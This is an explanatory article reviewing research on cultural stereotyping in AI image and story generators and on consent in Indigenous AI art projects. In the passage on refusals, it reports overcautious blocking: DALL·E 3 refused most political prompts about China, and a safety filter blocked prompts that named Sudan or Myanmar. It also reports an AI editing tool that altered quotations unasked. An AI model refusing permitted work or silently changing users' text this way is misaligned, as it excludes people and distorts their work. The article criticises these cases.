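Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, did this after a much larger study of the rewrites. Their baseline was 280 short English prompts about ordinary subjects, such as "a living room". They then added a place to each prompt and translated it into the place's language, for 31 combinations of place and language. They sent all 8,960 prompts to DALL·E 3, Google's Imagen 4 and OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5.

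When the DALL·E 3 system rewrote the prompt "an opposition politician in Australia", it described someone in a dark suit in front of the Sydney Opera House, with a koala in a eucalyptus tree in the foreground. It described a person doing sports in Egypt as running along the Nile past the pyramids, and it added snow-dusted buildings and a hint of the Finnish flag to a prompt about a lawyer in Finland.

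The researchers first measured how far each rewrite moved from the baseline. Another model turned both texts into lists of numbers, $e_0$ for the rewrite of "a living room" and $e_c$ for the rewrite of "a living room in Italy", and the distance was

$$1-\cos(e_0,e_c)$$

They call this markedness. It was lowest for the United States, at 0.21 to 0.31 depending on the system, and reached 0.47 for Finland. Rewrites of prompts that name no place are therefore closest to those for the United States. Language may account for part of the gap, since the baseline and American prompts were in English and the Finnish ones were not. High markedness is not a fault in itself, because a living room in Italy should differ from one in Texas.

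A second measure, called flattening, comes closer to measuring the stereotyping that critics complain about. It is the average of two fractions, prevalence and spread. Prevalence is the share of the added words that are distinctive of the place. Spread is the share of prompts that received at least one of the place's ten most distinctive words. A high spread means the same few words turn up whatever the subject.

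Switzerland and Finland scored highest. Words such as "snow", "alpine" and "chalet" went into nearly every prompt, including those about politics or advertising. For Egypt the distinctive words included "pyramid", "sphinx" and "pharaonic", and for Mexico "sombrero", "mariachi" and "cactus". This measure does not track disadvantage, since the two highest-scoring countries are rich and European, though Urman and colleagues present the rewriting mainly as a bias against non-Western and non-English-speaking places. The Swiss evaluators' reaction to Gemini shows that people can see their country heavily stereotyped without feeling demeaned.

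For the causal test, the researchers gave the original and rewritten prompts for the United States, Britain, Australia and India to two image generators that do not rewrite prompts, Flux 2 Dev and a fast version of Stable Diffusion XL. They kept all other settings the same. Another AI model described the pictures, and the researchers compared the words in its descriptions.

Outbacks and kangaroos became distinctive of Australia, and pubs and cobblestones of Britain, only in pictures made from the rewritten prompts. The flattening score rose from 0.75 to 0.86 with one generator and from 0.85 to 0.98 with the other. The same generators received both versions of the prompts, so the rewriting must have caused the difference.

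Prompt rewriting is only one cause. For India, the generators produced bindis, dhotis and curry even from the original prompts, and the rewrites added marigolds and the Taj Mahal. Across the three commercial systems, 33 to 46 percent of the distinctive words in descriptions of the pictures were already distinctive in the rewritten prompts. The rest came from later in the process.

The strict test covered only four countries and rewrites from one system, though a smaller check on Switzerland gave similar results. The study included no Indigenous peoples. The prompt that ChatGPT wrote for ABC News's Midjourney test contained similar stock details, but the journalists could read it. Users of the ordinary web versions cannot see the rewrites and typically cannot turn them off. Researchers can get the rewrites through some companies' programming interfaces, but xAI stopped returning them around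 March 2026, before Urman and colleagues could test its system.

### Scores that favour the costume

Researchers and developers often use AI models to check how well a picture matches its prompt, because human judges are slow and expensive. Alsudais tested three of these: CLIP, the similar model ALIGN, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini. All three gave higher average scores to pictures with traditional dress, although none of the prompts had requested it. GPT-4.1 mini gave these pictures an average of 80.0 out of 100, compared with 74.4 for the rest. Pictures of people jogging or playing soccer in impractical clothes also scored higher on average than pictures of people doing so in suitable clothes.

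Alsudais then removed the country's name from the prompt used for scoring. The preference for traditional dress reversed with ALIGN and, slightly, with GPT-4.1 mini, while CLIP's results were mixed. This suggests that traditional dress scored higher when the prompt named a country such as Egypt because a traditional costume is easier to recognize as Egyptian than a person in modern clothes.

The differences were mostly small, and Alsudais did not show that any company had trained a model on such scores. But a developer who used the scores to choose between two models would tend to pick the one with more stereotypes, and the scores would seem to justify that choice.

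### Describing a hangari to a generator

Rewriting a prompt can make the picture worse, but a better rewrite might improve it. Jeong and colleagues' method, Culture-TRIP, revises prompts with the help of some research. It leaves the image generator, Stable Diffusion 2, unchanged.

A program first looks up the unfamiliar item on Wikipedia, and searches the web if it finds too little there. A language model, Llama 3 70B, rewrites the prompt to include this information. It then scores the new prompt out of ten on each of five criteria. If the total is 40 or less, it writes suggestions for improvement and tries again, for up to five rounds.

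In Jeong and colleagues' example, an early description of the hangari explained that Koreans use these clay jars to ferment soybean and chilli paste. It scored poorly on comparison, so the feedback suggested likening the jar to a similar vessel from another culture. The next version mentioned the Japanese *donabe* and Chinese fermentation vessels. It also described the jar as having a rounded body, a narrow neck, two small handles and "rustic charm".

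| Criterion | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 9 | 9 |
| Background | 8 | 10 |
| Purpose | 7 | 9 |
| Visual detail | 6 | 8 |
| Comparable object | 4 | 8 |
| Total | 34 | 44 |

The process stopped at 44 points. Jeong and colleagues show the resulting picture beside a photograph of a real hangari and judge it a much closer match than the picture from the original prompt.

The improvement extended to items other than jars. In a survey, 66 people who were from one of the eight countries or knew it well ranked four pictures of an item from that country, with 1 as the best. The average rank for cultural representation was 2.73 with the original prompts and 2.18 with the full method. In direct comparisons, people thought the refined version matched its description better 61 percent of the time. The method helped most with items that were rare in the training captions. GPT-4o also rated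 the pictures, and its scores hardly changed.

But no Korean person checked the description before it went to the generator, and the language model scored its own work. A donabe is a cooking pot, usually wide and low, so the comparison that added four points describes the wrong shape. The "rustic charm" is much like the rustic table that OpenAI's system added to the South Indian game board described earlier.

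The results were worse for the *degchi*, a cooking pot the researchers had listed under Pakistan. The Wikipedia search returned an article about a fermented soybean food, and the web search returned advertising copy for brass pots. The finished prompt described the degchi as "traditional Indian". People in both countries use the pot, but a Pakistani viewer might reasonably object. Jeong and colleagues acknowledge that Wikipedia and the web have their own cultural biases.

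A more basic limitation is that none of the five criteria concerns permission. This hardly matters for a jar. For a Wandjina, the search might show both how the figure should look and that outsiders are not permitted to paint it, but only the information about its appearance could raise the score.

### Older and newer models

Image generators change quickly, so it matters which ones the researchers used.

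| Study | Image systems | When tested |
|---|---|---|
| Jeong and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 2 | Published 2025 |
| Ghosh and colleagues | Stable Diffusion XL, DALL·E 3 | March to May 2025 |
| Kiden and colleagues | Gemini web app | 2025 |
| Alsudais | DALL·E 3, Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 2025 |
| Urman and colleagues | DALL·E 3 | January 2025 |
| Urman and colleagues | Imagen 4, GPT-Image-1.5 | March and April 2026 |

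Alsudais added Gemini 3 Pro partly to see whether a newer model would do better. It produced somewhat less traditional dress than DALL·E 3 (25.7 percent versus 31.1 percent) but more impractical sports clothing (18.2 percent versus 13.6 percent). Its use of traditional dress also varied more by region. The two models come from different companies, so this is not a clean test of progress, but the problem persisted in the newer model.

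Urman and colleagues found similar stereotypes in all three systems they studied, the newest of which they tested in April 2026. To save money, they used a small language model, GPT-5.4 nano, to rewrite the prompts for GPT-Image-1.5. A larger model might write better prompts.

The results for Indigenous people come from Stable Diffusion XL and DALL·E 3 in the spring of 2025. The tests of newer models in the table covered only countries, so the earlier results may not reflect what a current generator does with "Indigenous American wearing a cap". Repeating that test on each new model, preferably with Indigenous judges, would cost little.

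### Collecting more pictures or asking more questions

Researchers disagree about what developers should do. One proposal is to collect more and better pictures from the communities that models depict inaccurately. Jeong and colleagues mention a project by Liu and colleagues (2024) that gathered cultural data from five countries and developed a training technique to reduce bias, but they object that this approach takes a lot of time and money. There is still good reason to collect more data, because a model trained on 49 captions about hangari has little to learn from, and a better prompt can only use shapes that the model has already learned.

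Ghosh and colleagues decline on principle to recommend collecting more data from Indigenous populations, and call such recommendations "extractivist". The term compares data collection to mining, where a company takes raw material from a place, makes it valuable somewhere else and leaves little behind. The raw material here would be pictures of people, clothes and ceremonies. The company would own the resulting model and might charge the community to use it. Ghosh and colleagues also cite research on how population data has contributed to human rights abuses. Some of Kiden and colleagues' workshop participants similarly feared exploitation and losing control of shared cultural data.

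A developer could reply that models already learn from pictures of these communities, many of them taken by tourists, charities and stock photographers. If developers don't ask the communities for better pictures, models will continue to learn from those supplied by outsiders. This argument is strong for everyday things such as breakfasts and jars, but much weaker for restricted designs, which a community may well prefer a model to imitate badly.

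Ghosh and colleagues are also more open to collecting data than the word "extractivist" suggests. They recommend tools for particular cultures, with training data and annotators from those cultures, and give the example of Kalaido.ai, an image generator that works in 17 Indian languages. They seem to object less to collecting pictures than to who collects them and who controls the result. The workshop participants also wanted communities to keep control of their data and to take part both before and after a system is built.

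Ghosh and colleagues also propose ways to handle vague prompts. A generator could decline to produce a default picture, offer several different ones or ask the user to be more specific. It might tell someone who requests a picture of a Mexican that generators often add sombreros, and ask whether to include them. None of these changes would require anyone to supply new pictures. Companies could also let users read the rewritten prompt and switch the rewriting off. Switching it off would remove the koala, but not the bindis that the image generators added on their own.

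However, asking the user a question helps only if they know the answer. Someone making a brochure about Canberra is unlikely to know that the Ngunnawal do not paint with dots. The developer also has to know what to ask. Sombreros are a famous stereotype, but few developers will know that the number of lines in a Rirratjingu design matters. Offering several pictures does not help if all of them are wrong, and variety can itself be inaccurate. Kiden and colleagues recall that Gemini once produced racially diverse Nazi soldiers because Google had tried to make its pictures of people more diverse.

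Refusing to generate an image comes closest to what the Wandjina's custodians want. One workshop participant suggested that a generator should decline to depict communities that have chosen to stay out of AI training, and tell the user it is not allowed to. But broad refusals also exclude people. In tests by Urman and colleagues, DALL·E 3 blocked 72 percent of political prompts about mainland China and under 17 percent of those about English-speaking countries. Alsudais had to leave Sudan, South Sudan and Myanmar out of a study because OpenAI's safety filter blocked prompts that named them.

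Another participant, from Myanmar, had tried almost every AI platform and could not get an accurate picture of Rohingya culture. He wanted the generators to include the Rohingya, so a refusal would not have helped him. Developers cannot tell from the training data which communities want to be depicted and which do not, so they would have to ask them, as they would before collecting their pictures.

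## Tests of how language models tell stories about minority cultures

Faults in a story are often harder to see than faults in a picture, such as a man shown in feathers when the prompt asked for a baseball cap. A language model can leave a people out of its stories, give them the same stereotyped role every time, or make a factual error about their customs. It can also attach local names and scenery to a plot from somewhere else. Researchers have looked for these faults in different ways, from counting names in half a million texts to having people from 71 places in India read stories about their own towns. As with images, most studies compared countries or regions, and only one of the main experiments has figures for Native American and Inuit characters.

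### Who appears in an American story

In *Laissez-Faire Harms*, Shieh, Vassel and colleagues (2024) studied whom language models write about when the prompt mentions no race. Between August and November 2023, they gave 100 prompts to five models: ChatGPT 3.5, ChatGPT 4, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 and PaLM 2. They collected 1,000 replies to each prompt from each model, for a total of 500,000 texts. The prompts asked for very short stories about Americans at school, at work, or with friends, siblings and partners. In half the prompts, the characters were equals, such as two people on a date. In the other half, one character had power over another or helped them, such as a star student mentoring a struggling one.

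The researchers estimated each character's race from the first name, mainly using Florida voter records in which people state their own race. About 72 percent of the Marias in those records are Latino, so each Maria in a story counted as 0.72 of a Latino character. In the stories about equals, 71 to 84 percent of characters were White, depending on the model and setting. Other groups typically appeared between a fifth and two-thirds as often as expected from their share of the population.

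This method works badly for Native Americans. The models produced hardly any names with even a 10 percent chance of belonging to a Native American, which Shieh and colleagues treat as severe omission. But many Native Americans have names like Sarah or John, and the method would have counted a Native American character named Sarah as mostly White. The researchers therefore also searched the texts for explicit terms, and got only 109 results for "Native American". Stories of a hundred words seldom state anyone's ethnicity, so that number alone does not prove much. The plots of the stories found this way are more revealing.

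### Sick elders and dreamcatchers

For the prompts with unequal characters, the researchers calculated a subordination ratio:

$$R_{\text{sub}}=\frac{p(\text{group}\mid\text{subordinate role})}{p(\text{group}\mid\text{dominant role})}$$

A ratio above 1 means that the group more often plays the person who needs help. In the school stories, Maria was the struggling student 13,580 times and the star 364 times, a ratio of about 37. In one story from Claude 2.0, a star student called John tutors Maria in Spanish, although she has just arrived from Mexico. Some published ratios are far higher, up to 1,300, but they come from names that almost never appeared in the dominant role, so a few more stories could change them a lot.

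The word "Inuit" appeared 13 times, always describing the subordinate character, who was a sick patient in 12 of those cases. In ChatGPT 4's version, an American doctor treats an unnamed elder by lantern light in an Alaskan village. The elder never speaks and thanks the doctor with a smile.

Native American characters had a favorable ratio, with 19 dominant appearances and 8 subordinate ones. But in 18 of the 19 dominant appearances, the character taught someone an old-fashioned hobby. In one story, Dale, "a Native American", shows a friend from New York how to make dreamcatchers with sacred feathers. Dreamcatchers come from the Ojibwe, but the story gives Dale no nation. In 68 of the 109 results, Native Americans were only a historical topic for a class to study. Dale's role becomes a stereotype when the models almost never make such a man a dentist or a star student, though one story about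 a man who makes dreamcatchers would be fine on its own.

Bedtime stories written by language models show a milder version of the same fault. *Biased Tales* (Rooein and colleagues, 2025) found that stories about non-Western children emphasized heritage, tradition and family much more than stories about Western children did. It also found that stories about girls contained about 55 percent more descriptions of appearance than stories about boys. A follow-up, *BIASEDTALES-ML* (2026), generated stories in eight languages to separate the effect of the language from that of the culture in the prompt.

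It is unclear when a story puts too much emphasis on a child's heritage. *Once Upon a Bias* (2026), a study of gender in children's stories, proposes that if the parent has not mentioned the child's interests, changing the child's gender should not systematically narrow the activities and roles in the stories. The same principle could apply to culture, so that a Ghanaian girl would be as likely as a Canadian girl to get a story about astronomy. However, a parent who mentions Ghana probably has a reason, and some families living abroad want stories about tradition. A model could include those traditions and still give the girl an interest in astronomy.

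### Chicken tikka at the Golden Temple

One AI-generated story described stalls selling chicken tikka near the Golden Temple, a Sikh holy place in Amritsar. A reader familiar with the city pointed out that selling meat there would break religious custom and upset visitors. In *TALES*, Bhagat, Bhatt and colleagues (2025) used comments like this from 24 people to draw up seven categories of misrepresentation. They then asked 108 people from across India to mark the faults in 540 stories by six models. Each person read five stories about a place they knew well, some in English and some in their own language.

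The readers found at least one fault in 88 percent of the stories and an average of 5.4 faults per story, but the categories included spelling, grammar and faulty logic as well as culture. Inaccuracies about objects, customs and beliefs averaged 0.8 per story in English. Only one person judged each story, and the researchers had trained that person to look for faults. Nobody read human-written stories for comparison, and a novelist from Delhi might also make mistakes about a small town in Andhra Pradesh.

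Bhagat and colleagues counted the culturally specific items in each story, such as foods, clothes and rituals, and calculated the share that the model got wrong. They also turned the readers' corrections into 1,683 quiz questions.

| Model | Faults per story | Cultural items per story | Items misrepresented | Correct answers to English questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.9 | 87.1 | 4.5% | 86.3% |
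| Gemma 3 27B | 5.2 | 73.5 | 7.1% | 72.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.8 | 75.9 | 8.3% | 79.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.5 | 45.7 | 8.6% | 82.2% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 6.5 | 62.0 | 10.9% | 72.2% |
| Aya 32B | 7.8 | 69.6 | 11.4% | 69.4% |

Llama had the fewest faults per story, partly because it left out so many cultural details that it could have got wrong. Stories in the less widely documented Indian languages had four times as many faults as those in English, mostly linguistic ones, but only half as many cultural inaccuracies, apparently because they also contained fewer cultural details.

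The questions came from mistakes in AI-generated stories, yet on average the models correctly answered 77 percent of those in English and 60 percent of those in Indian languages. Bhagat and colleagues conclude that most of the misrepresentations do not come from missing knowledge. For example, one story put a *mundavalya*, a wedding ornament for the bride and groom, on a guest. A model might correctly answer a direct question about who wears one and still make this mistake when asked only for a wedding story.

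This is probably right, but the quiz overstates the models' knowledge. About 43 percent of the English questions were multiple-choice or true-or-false, so guessing helped. Knowledge also clearly matters, since the model that did best on the quiz had the lowest share of misrepresented items and the one that did worst had the highest. Still, if a model can often answer correctly when asked, it would be worth prompting it to question its own draft before anyone reads it.

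### The same festival in 236 countries

In January 2025, Rettberg and Wigers of the University of Bergen asked gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to write 50 stories for each of 236 countries. The prompt was "Write a 1500 word potential Norwegian story", with the nationality changed for each country. For their paper, *AI-generated stories favour stability over change* (2025), they ran word counts on all 11,800 stories, closely read the Norwegian, American, Palestinian and Israeli ones, and sampled many others.

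Most of the stories had the same plot. A woman lives in a small town or returns to it from the city, and finds that people have lost touch with their traditions or that a developer threatens the town. She organises a community event, and the town recovers. In a Ghanaian story, the young people are absorbed in their phones until the heroine teaches everyone traditional dances at a festival. In the Norwegian stories, a girl called Freya or Astrid typically meets a forest spirit who warns her that the village is out of balance with nature. Twenty of the 50 Norwegian stories were titled "The Whispering Pines". Even in a Palestinian story where soldiers force villagers into a refugee camp, murals, poetry and vigils lead to a peace agreement, and the villagers go home.

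Rettberg and Wigers note that this closely resembles the plots of Hallmark films, which are sentimental American television films. They also suspect that training a model to avoid violent or offensive material removes much of what drives a story. OpenAI has published too little about its training for outsiders to tell how much each explanation contributes.

Norway's best-known folktales have almost the opposite plot. Their hero, the Ash Lad, leaves an oppressive family, defeats his opponents with cheerful tricks, and wins the princess and half the kingdom. He doesn't go home or organise a festival.

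A Norwegian editor fact-checking "The Whispering Pines" could replace Freya, a rare name in Norway today, and move the tall pines away from the fjord, where such forests don't usually grow. Every detail would then be right, but the story would still be about a woman who heals her village by reviving its heritage. An editor checking individual facts wouldn't correct the plot, which determines what counts as a problem, who can solve it and what a good ending looks like. The fault might not be apparent from this story alone, because a Norwegian could have written it. It becomes clear when stories about Ghana and the American Midwest have the same plot.

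The comparison with the Ash Lad is a little unfair, because the prompt did not ask for a folktale, and modern Norwegian novels would be a better match. Rettberg and Wigers also acknowledge that their minimal prompt may have caused some of the sameness. Even so, a plot that recurs across 236 countries cannot be distinctive of each one. The *TALES* experiment could not have detected this repetition, because its prompts supplied the plots. One asked for a story about a teenager who feels disconnected from their cultural roots until a school project about a local hero changes something, which is already close to the festival plot.

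*Which India Survives Translation?* (Rathore, 2026) reports a small experiment in which more recent models were asked for particular traditions instead of nationalities. Claude Sonnet and Gemini produced 54 texts based on the Pabuji epic of Rajasthan, classical Tamil poetry and Bengali folk tales. Rathore compared them with English versions of authentic texts, using the same cosine measure as the image researchers. The outputs for each tradition were closer to that tradition's authentic texts (0.55 to 0.66) than to those of the other two (0.41 to 0.56), so the models distinguished the traditions. But the outputs for different traditions also resembled each other (0.52 to 0.66), which Rathore interprets as partial homogenisation.

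This measure depends heavily on subject and vocabulary. A story that mentions Pabuji, cattle and the Marwar desert might score well even if it wrongly has Pabuji save the cattle by organising a festival. Rathore warns that such names may have raised the Rajasthani scores. Prompts in Hindi, Tamil and Bengali scored lower than English ones, with the Bengali score falling from 0.67 to 0.39. That drop may be a poor guide to the quality of the stories, because if the chatbots replied in Bengali, Rathore was comparing Bengali text with English text using a measuring model designed mainly for English.

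### Diwali with autocomplete

Language models can also change what people write about their own culture. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, recruited 60 Indians and 58 Americans who had each lived in one country all their lives. Everyone wrote four short texts in English. Three were about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and the fourth was an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. The researchers randomly assigned 36 of the Indians and 29 of the Americans to write with an autocomplete tool that used GPT-4o to suggest up to ten words at a time. Writers could accept or ignore each suggestion.

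The average cosine similarity between Indian and American texts on the same topic was 0.48 without the tool and 0.54 with it. The effect size was 0.44, measured by Cohen's *d*, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

The greater similarity alone doesn't show which group moved towards the other, since two groups who accept suggestions from the same model will sound more alike. So Agarwal and colleagues compared Indians who had the tool with Americans who did not, and Americans who had it with Indians who did not. The tool brought the Indians closer to unaided American writing (*d* = 0.22) than it brought the Americans to unaided Indian writing (*d* = 0.12). Both effects are small. Some of the gap may arise because the Indians used the tool more. Its suggestions supplied 53 percent of their text,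 compared with 42 percent of the Americans'.

The emails are better evidence that style changed as well as subject matter, because they contain no festivals or food. A simple classifier could tell Indian emails from American ones 83 percent of the time when people wrote without the tool, but only 60 percent when they wrote with it. Always guessing "Indian" would have been right for 55 percent of the emails written with the tool.

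The change is easy to see in the essays. One Indian writer, working without AI, described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with the family at Diwali. An essay written with AI suggestions described lights, sweets, family gatherings and a time "filled with happiness and warmth", which could also describe Christmas. A writer without the tool explained how to make Malabar-style biryani with nutmeg, while one who used it praised the dish's "rich flavors and spices". The AI versions contain no false sentences, so they would also pass a fact check.

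There is less evidence that the tool changed people's preferences. Its first suggestion for a festival was always Christmas, but the share of Indians who chose Christmas rose only from 12.5 to 13.9 percent. The number of essays about sushi rose from zero to three.

Writers may not always be able to refuse such suggestions. When Rettberg and Wigers submitted their paper on AI homogenisation, the journal ran it through an AI editing tool before sending it back. The tool had introduced American spelling, altered quotations and changed a researcher's surname from "Pérez y Pérez" to "Pérez and Pérez".

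### Stories with a teller, a place and a season

All these experiments test the content of stories. For many traditional stories, it also matters who tells them, where and when. Janke's earlier case studies showed that some Yolŋu paintings have an "inside" story that the artist may not disclose to everyone. In Rajasthan, performer-priests called Bhopas traditionally sing the Pabuji epic in front of a painted scroll.

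Where a story belongs can matter as much as who tells it. Janke writes in her 2026 guidance for the Australian Society of Authors that a story from one Country must not be mixed with another people's Country. Moving it without authority is a transgression even if the wording stays the same. Many Native American peoples also keep certain stories for winter. The Navajo, for example, traditionally tell Coyote stories only in the cold months. Aboriginal communities may also have mourning protocols about how people speak of someone who has died.

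A chatbot usually lacks information about who is asking and what that person is entitled to hear. It could check the date, but it would also need information about which season the story may be told in. Language models are good at combining material from many sources, but that is the wrong thing to do with these stories. Leaving out anything specific to a community, as ChatGPT did in ABC's test, according to its own reply, avoids one breach but produces a story that isn't tied to any Country.

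Printed books raise some of the same problems, since anyone can read stories meant only for winter at any time of year. But a community that agrees to a book can choose which version of a story to print, leave parts out and add a note about when to read it. A model trained on the book may reproduce the story without the note.

### Six questions for authors

Janke's guidance asks writers who use Indigenous stories, knowledge or cultural expressions to consider six things:

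- whether the right First Nations people have given prior and informed consent
- whether Indigenous people are involved in deciding to make the story public
- whether the story is culturally accurate
- whether it treats cultures, languages, symbols and practices with integrity
- whether it properly credits the Indigenous people involved
- whether it avoids sacred, secret or sensitive material

The questions draw on True Tracks, Janke's framework of ten principles, which also includes benefit sharing. Writers are responsible for the AI-generated stories they choose to publish, and Janke says they should still consider these issues.

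Accuracy is only one of the six questions, so a writer using a model that made no factual errors would still have five to answer. With AI output, some of them may be impossible to answer. A writer who finds a story in a book can look up who told it and ask their community. If a chatbot produces "an Aboriginal legend about a river", the writer has no reliable way to tell whether it is a close retelling of one people's story, a mixture of several or an invention. It would make more sense to approach a community first and use AI, if at all, for later tasks that the community has agreed to. Even then, the Diwali essays are a reason to check what an AI editor has removed.

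Janke points out that whoever writes down an oral story owns the copyright in the written version. The teller may therefore have no claim when a developer copies the text for training. The guidance can't change that and isn't binding. It is more likely to influence authors who already care about permission than people who publish dozens of AI-generated "legends" online.

### Novelists and other people's lives

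Writers have always imagined cultures other than their own, and many would resist having to ask permission. If novelists could write only about people like themselves, fiction would become more like memoir, and readers would lose books that made them care about strangers. Aboriginal novelists need the same freedom to invent white characters. Strict protocols could also lead cautious authors to leave Aboriginal people out of their books, which would misrepresent the country too.

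Janke's guidance has no rule that outsiders may never write about Indigenous people, though this is a strong argument against such a rule. Her questions are most demanding when a writer uses a story or knowledge that already belongs to someone. A novelist can invent an Aboriginal nurse in Sydney without retelling a clan's creation story. Harder cases fall in between. Thomas Keneally's 1972 novel *The Chant of Jimmie Blacksmith* takes the viewpoint of a young Aboriginal man whom white employers cheat and humiliate. Keneally, who is not Aboriginal, later said he would no longer presume to write from that viewpoint, though the book had brought colonial racism to many readers' attention.

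The freedom to imagine is also a weaker defence for someone who types one line into a chatbot, because that person has imagined very little. The 50 Norwegian stories are examples of what such prompts tend to produce. The defence is stronger for a writer who uses a model closely and critically. Rettberg and Wigers accept that developing a story in conversation with a model can produce far more interesting results than their bare prompt did.

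Defenders of AI could add that human outsiders invented the stereotypes. The silent Inuit elder and the Native American with ancient wisdom are stock figures from human books and films. To find out whether models do worse than human outsiders, researchers could give the readers in *TALES* an unlabelled mix of stories by both. If the human writers did just as badly, critics would have to object mainly to the number of AI stories and to the fact that no one is accountable for them.

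## Two AI art projects made with Indigenous participants

The Yawanawá of the Brazilian Amazon agreed to let an artist train an AI model on their paintings, and raised a lot of money from the results. A smaller research project, AIAI (Artificial Intelligence, Art and Indigeneity), gave Indigenous artists and writers from South America access to an image generator and asked what they thought of it. Everyone directly involved in these projects wanted to take part, whereas nobody asked the Ngunnawal before ChatGPT generated a Dreamtime story about their country. It is still unclear who can agree on behalf of a whole people, and how much later use that agreement covers.

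### Thirty paintings and a thousand videos

The Yawanawá live along the Gregório River, where they look after thousands of acres of rainforest. Refik Anadol, a Turkish-American artist who makes large moving abstractions from data, got to know some Yawanawá families during the pandemic. He told Art Basel in 2024 that he and his wife later spent a few weeks in the forest as the community's guests.

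Their collaboration, *Winds of Yawanawa*, went on sale in July 2023. According to Scorpios' *Refik Anadol*, Impact One commissioned it for Scorpios, a beach club and lifestyle brand. Sharma (2023) describes Impact One as an investment initiative that promotes "green-conscious economic solutions".

Two young sisters, Nawashahu and Mukashahu Yawanawá, made about 30 artworks for the project. Anadol's studio trained an AI model on these and its own work, then used the model to produce images for 1,000 "data paintings". Anadol says he wanted so many because more works would raise more money. Wind and temperature readings from sensors in the village of Aldeia Sagrada animate the images. According to the sale description on Deca, the works also incorporate traditional Yawanawá chants.

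Thirty pictures are very few for training an image model, and people with so little data often start from an existing model. It is unclear whether the studio did. If so, the works also depend on pictures by other people, who may not have agreed to their use.

The partners sold the data paintings as NFTs, entries on a public digital ledger (a blockchain) that record who owns an item. According to the OpenSea listing, each buyer got a 60-second video loop and a print signed by Anadol and Chief Nixiwaka, one of the Yawanawá leaders. The project also included a larger "data sculpture" in an edition of three.

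Public accounts of how the Yawanawá agreed mention friendship and an invitation, but no formal vote. Three chiefs, Nixiwaka, Putanny and Isku Kua, backed the project, and the sisters made paintings for it. So both leaders and artists agreed before the training began, which is much more consent than sellers of AI-generated dot paintings usually have.

### Where the money went

Anadol says the project raised $2.5 million for the Yawanawá, who he says number 1,000 people in three villages. That would be about $2,500 per person. The project's press release, *A Historic Collaboration* (PR Fire, 2023), said the proceeds would go directly to Instituto Nixiwaka, an organisation that represents Yawanawá communities. The plans included infrastructure in Aldeia Sagrada and an educational programme for another village, Nova Esperança. By late 2024, according to Anadol, the community was using the money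 to build up its village and create its first museum and school.

The distribution of the proceeds is only partly transparent, although Artnet News (2023) called it "inherently transparent" because it happens on a blockchain. Anyone can watch payments enter and leave a digital wallet, but the ledger does not show how the money is spent once somebody has exchanged it for Brazilian reais. Checking whether it paid for a school would require the institute's accounts. Anadol also did not say whether $2.5 million was the total from sales or what remained after costs.

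The Yawanawá may gain little if the works rise in value. Verse's *Winds of Yawanawa #649 by Yawanawa and Refik Anadol* lists the artist royalty as 0 percent, so a resale on those terms would pay them nothing.

In December 2026 the partners returned with *The Forest Remembers: Winds of Yawanawa* at Art Basel Miami Beach, a large art fair. They are showing the original 1,000 works alongside new canvases by the sisters and a set of prints of their drawings. The proceeds are again meant to support the community, but how much it will receive is not yet known.

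### Data centres and the forest

It seemed odd that the Miami show used AI to promote the protection of a rainforest. In *Why Did an Amazonian Indigenous Group Partner With Refik Anadol*, published in the art magazine Hyperallergic, Di Liscia (2026) asked the participants how they reconcile the project with the threat that data centres, mining and water use pose to Indigenous lands. United South and Eastern Tribes, an organisation of Native American nations, has documented this threat. Critics also use the term "data colonialism" to compare the technology industry's taking of data and resources to colonial rule.

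Chief Nixiwaka did not dispute that data centres use a lot of water and energy, but said, "There's no point in just criticizing and always staying on the outside." Technology will keep growing anyway, he said, and Indigenous people who are involved can carry the voice of the forest to where decisions are made. He could not answer for the industry, but he asked people who work with AI to look at the territories that supply its minerals and water. For the Yawanawá, the forest is a living being that they are part of, and an AI that learns from nature must also learn to respect it.

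Chief Putanny, who is also a spiritual leader, said criticism has to point to a way forward. Putanny wants to bring the spiritual and the forest into the technology, and values that Anadol brought something back to support the territory and its people.

"It will happen anyway" is often a poor excuse, because everyone involved in a harmful industry can use it. It is more convincing from a people of about 1,000, because turning down $2.5 million would not have stopped any data centres. There is less evidence that taking part gives them influence. The project helped bring three chiefs to the World Economic Forum in Davos in 2024, but nobody has shown that a technology company changed where it gets its water or minerals as a result.

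A thousand short videos probably account for a tiny part of AI's energy use. Critics have a better argument about publicity, since a beautiful artwork about the rainforest can make the industry look greener than it is. Mariana Maia, who helped to structure the collaboration, told Di Liscia that the contradiction is real and the project's benefits do not cancel out AI's environmental impact. But she said that Indigenous peoples should not have to avoid new technology to be consistent in defending their land, and that taking part need not mean endorsing an industry. That seems fair, since nobody expects other critics of data centres to give up the internet first.

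However, the Yawanawá can speak only for their own forest and cannot agree on behalf of a Native American nation whose water a data centre might use. João Harres of Instituto Nixiwaka proposed that projects using natural resources should at least direct part of their profits to preserving what exists today. This would help the Amazon, but the people living beside the data centre might get nothing.

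Commercialisation is a separate complaint. Loughborough University writes that at Dataland, a museum Anadol co-founded, "the nature/ethical-AI branding functions as commercial positioning" for a ticketed venue in a luxury retail complex. Similarly, Scorpios and Anadol can both improve their reputations by associating with Yawanawá spirituality. Anadol's defence, in an interview with Scorpios, is that AI can "connect cultures and create visibility". Visibility alone would be poor compensation, but the Yawanawá also got money and chose to sell. How they share that money among themselves seems more important than whether a beach club hosted the launch.

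### "These aren't my relatives!"

Thea Pitman of the University of Leeds, who leads AIAI, recalls in N8 CIR's *Thea Pitman* that the project began in 2022, when a colleague had the idea and discussed it with her and another researcher. An artist from Bolivia and the head of Thydêwá, a Brazilian organisation that works with Indigenous communities, helped to find 17 participants from Argentina, Bolivia, Brazil, Chile and Peru. In 2023 they met online, wrote prompts together and discussed the resulting pictures. They used Midjourney because one of the researchers was already playing with it.

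Alex Potiguara, an Indigenous researcher involved in a linked project, describes the results in *Povos indígenas e a (co)criação artificial* (2024). The organisers suggested that the artists start by asking for pictures of Indigenous peoples 50 years from now. Some artists then asked about territory, spirits or ancestors. The pictures of the future looked futuristic, but the people in them had no mobile phones and resembled those described by colonial chroniclers, or peoples who have had little contact with outsiders.

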